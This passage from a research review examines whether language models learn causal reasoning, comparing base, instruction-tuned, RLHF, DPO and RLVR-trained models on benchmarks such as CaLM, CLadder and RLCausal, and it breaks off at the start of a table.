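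In the reversed chain "B causes A. C causes B. D causes C," this shortcut gives the right answer for A and B, because B comes before A in the text, and the wrong answer for the other five pairs. If the questions covered all pairs equally, the shortcut would score 33%, 17%, 10% and 7% on reversed chains of three, four, five and six variables. A version of the forward-only model with no explicit tracking of word positions scored 41%, 24%, 18% and 13%. These scores are close enough that the model probably relied mostly on word order.

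Mixed chains make the shortcut fail during training, and the model trained on them did far better on reversed chains. One of the mixed training sets contained about 12,000 fully reversed chains, although Vashishtha and colleagues present full reversal as a structure that the models had not seen. The training set used for the table mixed in reversals in the same way, but fewer of them, so it probably contained several thousand fully reversed chains. The branching graphs are a fairer test, and the model beat guessing by 18 points on those with 12 variables. Long chains with random reversals are easier than they look because few questions about them need a long chain of inferences. Each arrow has an even chance of pointing either way, so only one four-arrow path in 16 has every arrow pointing forward.

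The model's rule also depended on the length of the variable names. With names of eight to ten characters, the accuracy of the model in the table fell to chance. Versions that did not explicitly track word positions did better, reaching 84% on six-variable chains after training on the same mixed chains.

Vashishtha and colleagues repeated the experiment with d-separation, a rule for telling from a causal graph whether variables are independent. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. A chain or a fork is blocked when we hold its middle variable fixed. A path is also blocked at a collider, a variable where two arrows meet, unless we hold the collider or one of its effects fixed. In the CLadder question about talent and effort, the collider is admission to an elite institution.

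On branching graphs, the small model scored 70% with five variables and 52%, about the same as guessing, with 12. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 47% and 48% on the same two graph sizes before any training on d-separation, and 80% and 67% after fine-tuning on the same kind of examples. So pretraining had not taught Llama to use d-separation, though it may have helped Llama learn the rule afterwards. Llama's higher scores after fine-tuning could also be due to its size, since it is more than a hundred times larger than the small model.

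The gains carried over only partly to other tests. On Corr2Cause, fine-tuning on transitivity raised Llama's F1 score from 18 to 37, and fine-tuning on d-separation raised it to 20. The score of 37 is above GPT-4's 29, but 72% of the claims the model accepted were invalid. On d-separation questions from CLEAR (not the same test as CLEAR-3K), accuracy rose from 60% to 70% with yes/no answers and from 33% to 50% with multiple choice. Judging by the percentages, each format seems to have had about 30 questions, so the gains would be three and five questions.

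As in pretraining, the model only read text and never intervened in anything. But Vashishtha and colleagues trained it to predict only the final "yes" or "no", because this looked more promising in early trials than predicting every token. The text also stated all the causal arrows outright. To a model with a vocabulary of 69 tokens, "causes" could just as well mean "is taller than", which is also transitive. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn a rule used in causal reasoning, but not that it learned what an intervention does. Vashishtha and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have picked up such rules from scattered examples on the web, but they did not test this.

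### Learning from observations alone

It is harder to learn what causes what from text that never mentions causes. In *Models with a Cause*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) study this problem for the tokens themselves, asking whether a model can learn which earlier tokens influence later ones. They prove that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from token sequences if the standard assumptions of causal discovery hold and the order of the tokens is known.

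Knowing the order of events helps because it rules out graphs that correlations alone cannot. In the Corr2Cause example where two chains and a fork all fit, knowing that A came before B and B before C leaves only the chain from A through B to C, if there are no hidden common causes.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from mixtures of Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one. In a mixture, each sequence comes from one of several chains, without a label showing which. Two sequences from a mixture are equally probable if they start with the same symbol and contain the same steps in a different order. For example, ABAA and AABA both start with A and contain one step from A to B, one from B to A, and one from A to A. The transformers learned this property and the independence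 relations between symbols by ranking sequences correctly from more to less probable, without matching the exact probabilities.

This is encouraging for next-token prediction, because the models received no causal labels. But everything they learned is on the first rung. Chi and colleagues also point out that ordinary sentences often mention an effect before its cause, so even a model that perfectly captured how each word depends on earlier words would still have to infer how the events are related.

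*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* moves on to the second rung. The researchers generate an invented world from an SCM with a known graph, in which each variable is true or false and follows a logical rule. They turn observations of that world into text, fine-tune language models on it, and test them on simple predictions, associations and interventions. For example, a pump might run only when the power is on and a valve is open, and a field might flood whenever the pump runs. The model would read descriptions of what happened on many different days, and might then be asked what would happen if someone closed the valve.

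The models learned individual mechanisms, such as what makes the pump run. They also handled changes in how often each situation occurred, as long as the training text included some examples from the new distribution. They performed poorly when they had to combine mechanisms into chains they had not seen, handle new kinds of scenario, or apply what they had learned for one task to a related one. The researchers conclude that the models store local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the whole world.

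Vashishtha and colleagues' small model combined arrows into longer chains, but the question listed every arrow. In the synthetic worlds, a model has to retrieve each mechanism from its parameters and then combine them, as it would with causal facts read in separate documents during pretraining. That difference could explain much of the gap between the two results, though the synthetic-world models also had to infer the mechanisms from observations. A researcher could separate the two difficulties by stating the invented world's mechanisms in the question and asking about the same interventions again.

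## What instruction tuning and human feedback change

Scores on causal tests can change a lot after instruction tuning and RLHF, for three different reasons. The model may have learned to answer in a format the tester can score, become more likely to say "yes", or gotten better at telling causes from non-causes.

Accuracy mixes all three. For yes/no questions, a method from psychology called signal detection theory can separate readiness to say "yes" from judgement. Suppose a model rates how plausible each causal link is and says "yes" above some cutoff. Lowering the cutoff makes it accept more pairs of events, causal or not, without judging them any better. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") removes the effect of the cutoff:

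d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of causal pairs accepted) − Φ⁻¹(share of non-causal pairs accepted)

Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that accepts 84% of causal pairs and 50% of non-causal ones has a d′ of about 1, as does a more cautious model that accepts 50% of causal pairs and 16% of non-causal ones. A model that guesses has a d′ of 0. The measure assumes that the ratings of both kinds of pair follow bell curves of the same width, which is at best roughly true.

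### Tuned and untuned models in CaLM

Chen and colleagues made a large early comparison of training stages with CaLM in 2024. They tested 28 models released between 2020 and 2023 on 126,334 questions covering 46 causal tasks in English and Chinese. Ten were base models, eight had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and ten had both SFT and RLHF.

Chen and colleagues averaged the accuracy of each group on 21 types of question. The RLHF group scored highest on 18. The SFT group beat the base models on only 13, usually by a small margin. If SFT and base models were equally good and the question types were independent, the SFT group would win on at least 13 about one time in five. They conclude that RLHF can modestly improve causal reasoning, while SFT on data unrelated to causality does little for it. They suggest fine-tuning on causal data instead. However, the models that Clarke and colleagues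 fine-tuned on CLadder probably learned only patterns in the wording.

The models in these groups also differ in size, age and maker, so the same ranking could appear even if RLHF had no effect. The RLHF group includes GPT-4, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5-turbo, while the base group includes the four original GPT-3 models from 2020, one of which has only 0.35 billion parameters. The SFT group includes WizardCoder, a model tuned for programming.

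Chen and colleagues also see a hint that RLHF helps, because GPT-3.5-turbo overtakes text-davinci-003 on the two upper rungs. But they list both models as trained with RLHF, so the reversal must come from a difference in how OpenAI applied it or from something else.

Tuning also complicates their finding that accuracy does not rise steadily with size when models from different developers are compared. The 20-billion-parameter group scored unusually well, but its only model, InternLM-chat, had both SFT and RLHF. The smaller groups mix tuned and untuned models. The sizes for GPT-4 and Claude 2 are also estimates from Wikipedia and blog posts.

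### Learning the answer format

In CaLM, ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, and text-ada-001, its instruction-tuned counterpart, are close to a matched pair, although OpenAI has not published the size of the tuned version. Averaged over all question types and prompts, ada scored 22.9% and text-ada-001 scored 25.3%. With three worked examples in the prompt, however, ada scored 36.2% and text-ada-001 only 33.2%. Examples show a model what an answer should look like, so they can give a base model some of what instruction tuning provides. Neither model was good at the tasks themselves. They beat guessing on only 29.1% (ada) and 25.9% (text-ada-001) of the combinations of question type and prompt.

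Worked examples had an even larger effect on CaLM's yes/no calculation questions, raising average accuracy by between 20 and about 60 points. A gain of 60 points means the models started at 40% or lower, below the 50% expected from guessing, so many of their original answers were probably unreadable. The examples may also have shown the models how to do the calculation.

Some problems with the answer format remained after tuning. For calculations, the prompt asked for a number to four decimal places and gave "0.1234" as an example. Some models returned 0.1234 for every question in a task, and even GPT-4 repeatedly gave that answer. On yes/no tasks, Chen and colleagues counted 153 cases in which a model answered "yes" to every question and 77 in which it always answered "no".

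### Changing a right answer when challenged

According to Chen and colleagues, the main harm of RLHF is that it makes models abandon correct answers too easily. After a model answered, they used follow-up prompts that cast doubt on the answer or told the model to disregard it. Models trained with RLHF changed their answers more often, and across all 28 models, changes from right to wrong were more common than changes from wrong to right.

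The base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters are a matched pair. The chat version, which had SFT and RLHF, was considerably less stable, but the comparison doesn't show which kind of tuning was responsible. Vicuna, which had only SFT, switched from right to wrong more often than any other model, at a rate above 20%.

Keeping an answer when challenged is also of doubtful value if the model ignores what the user writes. The original GPT-3 models hardly ever changed an answer, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the models' poor ability to follow instructions. The ada model kept 96.7% of its answers when challenged, compared with 84.7% for text-ada-001, but most of the answers ada kept were wrong.

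### A growing readiness to say "yes"

OpenAI's models of 2022 and 2023 show a strong shift towards answering "yes". In *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested four of them on COPA and e-CARE in two formats. The model either chose between two options or saw each option separately and said whether there was a causal relationship. In the second format, the correct answers for the man who fell unconscious are "yes" to the blow on the head and "no" to the stolen wallet. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the percentages they reported.

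| Test | Model | Chose the right option | Causal pairs accepted | Non-causal pairs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | text-davinci-002 | 94.4% | 55.6% | 92.4% | 1.57 |
| | text-davinci-003 | 93.2% | 80.4% | 82.3% | 1.78 |
| | GPT-3.5-turbo | 96.3% | 96.3% | 43.2% | 1.62 |
| | GPT-4 | 98.1% | 97.9% | 38.5% | 1.74 |
| e-CARE | text-davinci-002 | 78.4% | 18.5% | 95.2% | 0.77 |
| | text-davinci-003 | 76.7% | 41.0% | 86.4% | 0.87 |
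| | GPT-3.5-turbo | 79.1% | 75.5% | 66.9% | 1.13 |
| | GPT-4 | 84.5% | 84.8% | 57.5% | 1.22 |

GPT-4 accepted nearly every causal pair on COPA, but also most of the non-causal ones, so its accuracy was only 68.2% when it judged pairs separately. Across the four models, d′ on COPA shows no clear trend, so most of the change there comes from a lower cutoff for accepting a pair as causal. On e-CARE, which needs more specialised knowledge, the later models also became better at separating the two kinds of pair.

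Gao and colleagues also asked models whether two events in a sentence were causally related. In one sentence, a woman suspended from her job at a food plant returns with a gun, kills two women and injures another worker. The events "suspended" and "injuring" are labelled as causally related. On EventStoryLine, one of three collections of such sentences, GPT-4 correctly identified 94.7% of the causal pairs but only 41.4% of the non-causal ones. Its F1 score was 42.2, compared with 45.6 for BERT, a much smaller model trained on the task, and 67.9 for the best specialised system.

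The models did much better when they had to explain a causal link. Human judges accepted 85% of GPT-4's explanations, compared with 89.5% of those written by people. The question in that task states that the link exists, so a tendency to infer causes too often doesn't lower a model's score.

### Why OpenAI's releases can't isolate human feedback

Gao and colleagues suspected that RLHF had made the models too likely to infer causation. Comparing successive commercial releases can't show whether they were right, because OpenAI also changed other things between releases. According to Gao and colleagues, OpenAI used RLHF to turn text-davinci-002 into text-davinci-003, then trained that model further on conversations to make GPT-3.5-turbo. OpenAI did not disclose how it made GPT-4, which may differ in size, data and every stage of tuning.

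Only the step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 looks like a test of RLHF, and the results are mixed. On COPA and e-CARE, text-davinci-003 accepted more causal and non-causal pairs. On all three collections of sentences, it accepted fewer of both. On EventStoryLine, its acceptance of causal pairs fell from 80.0% to 74.4%, but its rejection of non-causal pairs rose from 43.1% to 67.7%. As a result, d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of pair, rose from 0.67 to 1.12.

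The share of non-causal COPA pairs that the model rejected fell most sharply at the next step, from 82.3% to 43.2%, when OpenAI added the conversations. Gao and colleagues also examined 100 mistakes by each of three models and found that the share involving an invented condition to connect the events rose from 31% for text-davinci-003 to 39% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 45% for GPT-4. They suggest that conversational training encourages longer answers that stray from the sentence.

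They also propose a cause in the pretraining text, where people often write that one event caused another but rarely write that two events are unrelated. This could explain why the models lean towards "yes" in general, but it can't explain why they leaned further after tuning.

Changing the prompt can also shift this tendency without any training. When Gao and colleagues put one causal and two non-causal examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003's acceptance of causal pairs on EventStoryLine rose from 74.4% to 92.4%, and its rejection of non-causal pairs fell from 67.7% to 35.3%. Asking about a "one-step" causal relationship instead lowered acceptance to 44.4% and raised rejection to 91.7%. These shifts are about as large as those between releases, so part of the difference between two models may come from how each responds to a particular wording.

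### FLAN-T5 with and without human feedback

To test RLHF directly, Gao and colleagues applied it to FLAN-T5-Large, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, using a public collection of human preferences from Anthropic. They then compared the original and RLHF-trained models on the same sentences.

| Sentences from | Causal pairs accepted, before → after | Non-causal pairs rejected, before → after |
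|---|---|---|
| EventStoryLine | 91.1% → 97.9% | 18.6% → 1.5% |
| Causal-TimeBank | 82.6% → 99.0% | 23.0% → 0.9% |
| MAVEN-ERE | 93.5% → 99.4% | 12.8% → 0.8% |

The two versions share the same starting model and differ only in the added training, so they allow a controlled comparison that the commercial releases don't. It shows that RLHF can push a model towards answering "yes". On EventStoryLine, d′ also fell from 0.45 to slightly below zero, so the model lost what little ability it had to tell causal pairs from other pairs.

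But FLAN-T5 was already accepting more than three quarters of the non-causal pairs as causal before RLHF, and a model with so little ability may react differently from a strong one. On the same three collections, text-davinci-003 answered "yes" less often after its RLHF. The two results are compatible if the effect of RLHF depends partly on which responses the feedback rewards.

Gao and colleagues looked for an explanation in Anthropic's data. "Yes" appears about twice as often as "no" in the preferred responses, and only 10.29% of the "why" questions contain "not". Both patterns could bias a model toward inferring that a causal link exists, but they didn't test this by retraining on balanced data. Because FLAN-T5 was already instruction-tuned before the experiment, the experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

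### Matched stages in newer models

LLaMA and Alpaca offer a cleaner test of instruction tuning, because Alpaca is an instruction-tuned version of the original 6.7-billion-parameter LLaMA. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that both scored around chance on CLadder, so instruction tuning was not enough to make a model of that size good at CLadder's questions. The untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 also scored around chance. Its instruction-tuned successors did somewhat better, but the cause is again uncertain because OpenAI has not published enough detail about how it trained them.

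*Fixing It in Post* (2025) also covers preference training. It fine-tunes copies of one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on different collections of instructions, then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without the reinforcement learning used in RLHF. For the versions tuned on the Tülu and SmolTalk collections, DPO notably improved scores on every reasoning benchmark and on HellaSwag, the test about everyday scenes. Scores on instruction-following tests improved especially strongly, so some of the other gains may come from better-formed answers. None of these benchmarks is designed specifically to test causal reasoning.

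OLMo 2 allows a closer look at whether tuning changes the information a model holds or only what it writes. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests how well the 7-billion-parameter model recalls information from the prompt before tuning and after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The model failed 194 of 400 attempts before tuning, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR.

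The study also trained a probe, a small classifier that extracts the correct information from the model's internal activity. The probe's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% after SFT and then levelled off. If SFT had changed only the form of the final answer, the probe's accuracy should have stayed the same. However, the base model may have held the same information in a form that was harder to extract. Most of the gain on causal questions might also come at SFT, but these questions require more than recall.

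Olmo 3 also has public checkpoints for each stage, but testers would have to choose carefully which ones to compare. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), fine-tuning for its 7-billion-parameter Instruct model starts from a version already trained on about 2.3 million examples of written reasoning produced by two other models, rather than from the base model. Comparing the base model with the fine-tuned Instruct model would therefore mix the effects of instruction tuning with those of the reasoning examples. Comparing the fine-tuned Instruct model with its DPO version, which uses about 260,000 preference pairs, would be a fairer test of preference training. Researchers do not appear to have published scores on a causal benchmark for all of these stages.

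Tuned models still infer causal relationships that the evidence doesn't support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, used a classic psychology task in which the reader judges from a series of cases whether one event produces another. If patients recover equally often with and without a drug, for example, the cases give no reason to think that the drug works. Every model they tested made this kind of mistake, and people make it too. Because the study had no matched base models, it can't show whether tuning made the mistake worse.

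### Whether answers depend on the written reasoning

Tuning can also change how a model uses its chain of thought. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one tuned with SFT, and one tuned with SFT and then DPO. The researchers gave all three the same four worked examples. They altered the written reasoning, for instance by replacing its numbers with random digits, and measured how much accuracy changed. They also kept the reasoning fixed and altered the instruction, by rewording it or adding a hint that pointed to a wrong answer.

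| Mistral-7B | Effect of changing the reasoning | Effect of changing the instruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.4 points | 11.1 points | 31.3% |
| After SFT | 17.9 points | 15.6 points | 30.0% |
| After DPO | 13.8 points | 6.6 points | 27.5% |

Ideally, a model's answer would depend on its reasoning and not on irrelevant changes to the instruction. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the answer less dependent on the reasoning and more sensitive to irrelevant changes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) made it less sensitive to those changes, but also less dependent on the reasoning.

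Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, later expressed each effect as a share of the largest possible effect. On that scale, the influence of the instruction fell from 36.9% in the base model to 19.7% after DPO. Nearly all of the fall came from addition problems, where the base model's figure was 100% but not statistically significant. Without addition, both versions average about 24%. The evidence that DPO makes answers less sensitive to the instruction is therefore weaker than the overall figures suggest.

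These experiments use causal methods to study the model, but their questions are about arithmetic and logic, so they don't measure whether the model can answer a causal question. A model could get the hospital question right while ignoring the calculation it had just written, or it could choose the wrong formula and still base its answer on the resulting calculation.

The effect of tuning may also differ between models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much models' explanations of their own answers help to predict their behaviour. In Olmo 3, the score generally improved during the tuning stages at both sizes tested, but SFT for the Instruct models lowered it below their starting checkpoint's score.

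## What reinforcement learning on checkable answers adds

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model only for answers that pass an automatic check. For causal questions, a program that has the full structural causal model (SCM) can generate as many new questions as needed and calculate the right answer to each.

### How one training step works

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example. Each question in its dataset, RLCausal, describes a structural causal model (SCM) with ten binary variables, v0 to v9. The prompt lists every arrow and gives the probability of each variable for every combination of its direct causes. A typical question asks for the distribution of v6 after someone sets v8 to 1, and the answer is a pair of probabilities such as [0.42, 0.58]. The language model has all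 the information it needs, but it can't draw on familiar words.

One training step goes like this:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to the same question, each with its reasoning and a final answer. The solutions differ because the model samples its words at random.
2. A program compares each final answer with the exact one and gives the solution a reward.
3. The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares each reward with the average of the 32.
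4. It then adjusts the model to make the above-average solutions more likely and the others less likely.

The reward is 0.8 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 if the program can find an answer in the text and 0.1 if that answer has the right number of entries. An answer p counts as correct if its total variation distance from the true distribution q is within 0.01:

D(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

For a variable with two values, this is the difference between the two probabilities of a 1, so 0.58 and 0.70 are 0.12 apart.

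RLVR does not grade the reasoning. If all 32 final answers are wrong, the model can learn only about the format, because no solution earns a higher reward for its calculation. RLVR therefore works only if the model already sometimes answers correctly.

### Results by rung and model size

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, training each copy on 8,000 questions from a single rung. For comparison, they trained other copies on the correct answers with supervised learning. The table shows accuracy on new SCMs for models trained and tested on the same rung. It leaves out questions where the observation or intervention made no measurable difference to the answer.

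| Rung | Parameters | Before training | After RLVR | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 3 billion | 7.2% | 26.3% | 36.0% |
| | 7 billion | 18.6% | 57.4% | 40.4% |
| | 32 billion | 58.7% | 78.0% | 48.0% |
| Intervention | 3 billion | 16.5% | 50.0% | 56.4% |
| | 7 billion | 51.0% | 90.4% | 58.2% |
| | 32 billion | 89.4% | 97.4% | 69.8% |
| Counterfactual | 3 billion | 3.7% | 7.0% | 10.7% |
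| | 7 billion | 7.3% | 13.6% | 15.3% |
| | 32 billion | 11.0% | 16.4% | 18.1% |

Intervention questions are easier than association questions here, which reverses the usual order of the ladder of causation. When the whole structural causal model (SCM) is known, answering an intervention question takes only a forward calculation from causes to effects. An association question also requires the model to reason backwards, because an observation is evidence about the causes of what was observed.

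RLVR beat supervised training on both of these rungs at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, but not at 3 billion. Before training, the smallest model tried to calculate and usually failed. After RLVR, it answered without calculating in about 80% of cases. It still scored 90% on the easiest intervention questions, but 9% on medium ones. The easiest questions involve at most two relevant variables, so the answer is often a number in the prompt.

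Training on one rung also helped on others. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 87.5% on intervention questions after training only on association, and 86.3% after training only on counterfactuals, even though it never learned to answer counterfactual questions. Much of what RLVR improved must therefore be skills the rungs share, such as combining probabilities correctly.

### A change in how the models calculate

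Most of these questions require the model to sum over variables whose values nobody has stated. In one example, v5 affects v0, v0 affects v6, and someone has set v1 to 0. The probability that v5 is 0 is 0.24. A model can write out every combination at once:

P(v6 = 0) = 0.65 × 0.61 × 0.24 + 0.65 × 0.47 × 0.76 + 0.04 × 0.39 × 0.24 + 0.04 × 0.53 × 0.76 ≈ 0.347

Or it can remove one variable at a time:

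- P(v0 = 0) = 0.61 × 0.24 + 0.47 × 0.76 = 0.5036
- P(v6 = 0) = 0.65 × 0.5036 + 0.04 × 0.4964 ≈ 0.347

Both methods are valid, but the single sum doubles in length with every extra variable, and its products get longer too. RLVR moved the models towards the step-by-step method. On the hardest association questions, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions that used this method rose from 11% to 68%, while the share that used a single sum fell from 63% to 1%. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the solutions, 80 for each condition, and its labels matched a researcher's in 37 of 40 checks.

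Reasoning mistakes fell less consistently. These include treating an intervention as an observation or assuming that two variables are independent when they are not. On intervention questions, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions with such a mistake fell from 40% to 16%. On the hardest association questions, the share stayed at about 90%, despite the change of method.

### Why counterfactuals did not improve much

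Answering a counterfactual question in RLCausal requires a method called a twin network. The solver copies every variable, so that the original set represents what happened and the copy represents what would have happened. It gives both sets the same random inputs, then applies the observation to the original and the intervention to the copy.

In the hospital example, suppose a treated patient of unknown severity recovered, and we ask how likely she was to recover without the drug. In RLCausal's SCMs, each variable has a separate random input for each combination of its causes. Unlike in the SCM from the first section, her recovery with the drug therefore gives no direct information about how she would have responded without it. But her recovery does make it less likely that she was severely ill. Severe cases make up 80% of treated patients, but only 200 of the 290 who recovered, or 69%.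 Her probability of recovering without the drug is therefore 0.69 × 0.4 + 0.31 × 0.8, or about 0.52. A model that ignored her recovery and only calculated the effect of withholding the drug from everyone would answer 0.60.

Lu and colleagues found no attempt at a twin network in the solutions they read, before or after training. Describing the method in the prompt didn't help. Since the models never tried it, RLVR had no successful examples to reinforce.

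The comparison with supervised training is less clear than it looks in the table. The filter left only 712 of the 8,000 counterfactual questions, and the gaps at the two larger sizes are under two points, so they could be due to chance. On all 8,000 questions, RLVR was well ahead, by 66.2% to 51.0% at 7 billion parameters and 73.3% to 59.2% at 32 billion. But most of the questions the filter removed don't test counterfactual reasoning, because a model can ignore part of the question and still answer correctly.

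The models could also handle counterfactuals when no probabilities were involved. Lu and colleagues rewrote 790 CLadder questions in which the causes fully determine the outcome. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on them rose from 67.5% to 84.9% after RLVR on counterfactuals, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 99.0% before this training.

### The tolerance and the missing reasoning

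Lu and colleagues also re-scored the answers with tolerances of up to 0.2. Many of the supervised models' wrong answers were roughly right, while the RLVR models were more often precise. So part of RLVR's lead comes from careful arithmetic. But a loose tolerance can also mark a causal mistake as correct. With a tolerance of 0.2, a model would get full marks for giving the recovery rate among the hospital's treated patients (0.58) instead of the rate if everyone were treated (0.70).

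A bigger problem is that the supervised models had to answer directly, while the RLVR models wrote out their reasoning. Even without extra training, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 89.4% on intervention questions when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 69.8% after supervised training on direct answers.

To separate the two effects, Lu and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 32 solutions to each training question, then fine-tuned it on the correct ones.

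| 7-billion model | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with reasoning | 18.6% | 51.0% | 7.3% |
| Supervised, answers only | 40.4% | 58.2% | 15.3% |
| Supervised, with its own correct reasoning | 40.4% | 75.8% | 10.3% |
| RLVR | 57.4% | 90.4% | 13.6% |

Adding the reasoning closes more than half of the gap between answer-only training and RLVR on intervention questions, but none of it on association questions. Lu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to RLVR's use of fresh solutions from the model as it improves. RLVR also had far more solutions to learn from, about 1.9 million over its 7,500 steps, compared with 256,000 for the supervised version.

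### From 27% to 93.5% on CaLM

Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) report a much larger gain in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Their dataset, CauGym, covers seven of CaLM's numerical tasks. They first gave the model a little supervised training on worked solutions, then trained it with GRPO on 3,500 questions.

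| Task | Untrained | After supervised start | After RLVR | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 59.4% | 63.4% | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| Controlled direct effect | 36.4% | 55.0% | 99.4% | 59.0% |
| Effect on the treated | 21.0% | 15.6% | 90.0% | 30.0% |
| Natural direct effect | 44.2% | 29.4% | 94.0% | 43.0% |
| Natural indirect effect | 21.2% | 43.4% | 93.0% | 72.0% |
| Probability of necessity (bounds) | 1.4% | 78.8% | 92.8% | 45.0% |
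| Probability of sufficiency (bounds) | 6.6% | 71.4% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Average | 27.2% | 51.0% | 93.5% | 55.4% |

Further supervised training instead of RLVR brought the average to 70.2%, while DPO reached only 52.4%.

These gains are impressive, but the trained model had been trained on the same kind of question as the test. Chen, Chen and Lu built their training set with CaLM's method for generating questions, while o3 had to infer the task from the prompt. The prompt specifies a number to four decimal places, usually with a "yes" or "no", in a fixed data format, and only an exact match counts as correct.

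About 85% of the gain from the supervised start came from the two tasks on bounds, where accuracy rose from almost zero to more than 70%. Accuracy fell on two other tasks. The model probably learned which formulas the bounds tasks require and how to present the result. It is unlikely to have gained a general grasp of causation from so little training with such uneven effects.

The next gain, from 51.0% to 93.5%, also came partly from better output. Chen, Chen and Lu classified the failures on each of the seven tasks. After the supervised start, an average of about 27% of answers failed because the model repeated itself or strayed from the question, and another 17% failed because it chose the wrong variables to adjust for. After RLVR, those figures were 0% and 3%. The largest part of the gain therefore came from finishing a relevant answer, but the better choice of variables is a real improvement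 in causal reasoning.

### An answer that contradicts its question

The trained model may also have learned a convention that is wrong in plain English. In a sample question on the effect on the treated, "appearance" is high with probability 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low and 0.0511 when congestion is high, and nothing confounds the two. The question is whether, for those with low congestion, appearance would have been more likely to be high if congestion had been high. The probability would have been lower by 0.3847, but the official answer is "yes" and 0.3847, because the formula subtracts the hypothetical probability from the actual one.

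The CaLM question about parental income in the first section has the same reversal, and CauGym's template for this task suggests that the reversal is common. A careful reader would be marked wrong each time. OpenAI's o3 scored 30% on this task and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32%, while RLVR raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 15.6% to 90.0%. Some of that gain probably came from the model learning this convention.

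Chen, Chen and Lu report an average of 5.9% for Qwen3-235B, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, which is another sign that format matters. The model scored 0% on four tasks and 0.4% on average treatment effects, but 23% on natural direct effects, which are harder to calculate. A model that simply lacked the ability would be unlikely to do better on the harder task. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 59.3% on CaLM without extra training. Its evaluation used a wider set of CaLM's questions and may have marked them differently, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Even so, it's hard to believe that the much larger model was ten times worse.

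### Reworded questions and missing information

Chen, Chen and Lu changed the test questions in several ways to check what the models had learned.

In the rewording test, DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the questions without changing the numbers. The models trained with GRPO or a similar method, PPO, averaged 85.7%, and the supervised model scored 62.2%. DeepSeek-R1 itself improved from 57.0% to 65.2%, possibly because the rewording repaired some faulty questions. In the printed example, the reworded question asks whether the probability would be reduced, so the official answer, "yes", is now correct. If the rewording did repair questions, the test does not measure robustness alone.

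Another version of the test also removed the sentence that names the quantity to calculate. The two reinforcement learning methods still averaged 89.6%, while the supervised model fell to 39.5%. But a model trained with RLVR only on questions with meaningful variable names scored 89.1% on the standard test and 52.7% on this one. Practice with random names and nonsense words seems to have kept the main RLVR model from relying on familiar wording.

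A third version contains only confounded cases. Every question needs back-door adjustment, so comparing two stated probabilities gives the wrong answer. The model trained with GRPO scored 86.5%, the model with supervised training 53.9% and DeepSeek-R1 40.7%. This is the best evidence that RLVR taught the model a causal procedure as well as a format.

**Missing information.** The last version removes two probabilities that the answer needs. After GRPO, 86.5% of answers recognised that information was missing, up from 51.9% after the supervised start. But the prompt told the models what to write if information was missing, and this was true of every question, so a model that always declined would have scored 100%. *CausalDS* is a harder test of this skill because it mixes answerable and unanswerable questions.

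Gains on other benchmarks were smaller. Accuracy rose from 57.7% to 71.9% on CLadder and from 43.3% to 47.2% on CLEAR. On the easy version of CausalProbe, where the answer comes from a news article, accuracy rose only from 80.3% to 80.5%.

The models' gains depended on more than their size. On CaLM, GRPO raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 15.4% to 58.5%, an 8-billion Llama model from 21.3% to 86.1%, and a 32-billion Qwen model from 29.6% to 91.6%. The Llama model gained much more than the smaller Qwen model despite being only slightly larger, so the starting model's earlier training must matter too.

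### Training on simulators that grow

Lu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model stopped calculating when it trained on ten-variable SCMs. Astorga and colleagues had more success with the same model by starting with small SCMs. In their method, CauSim, a language model writes an SCM as a program and adds one variable at a time, checking after each addition that the program still runs. The variables have meaningless four-letter names.

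Their training closely resembles RLVR. The model attempts each question, a program checks the answer, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the correct solutions only. Training moves from SCMs with two variables to four, six and eight, and at each size the improved model writes the next batch of solutions. With the same number of questions, this worked better than training only on small SCMs, only on large ones, or on solutions that the original model had written in advance for all sizes.

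| Model | SCMs with nonsense names | SCMs with medical names |
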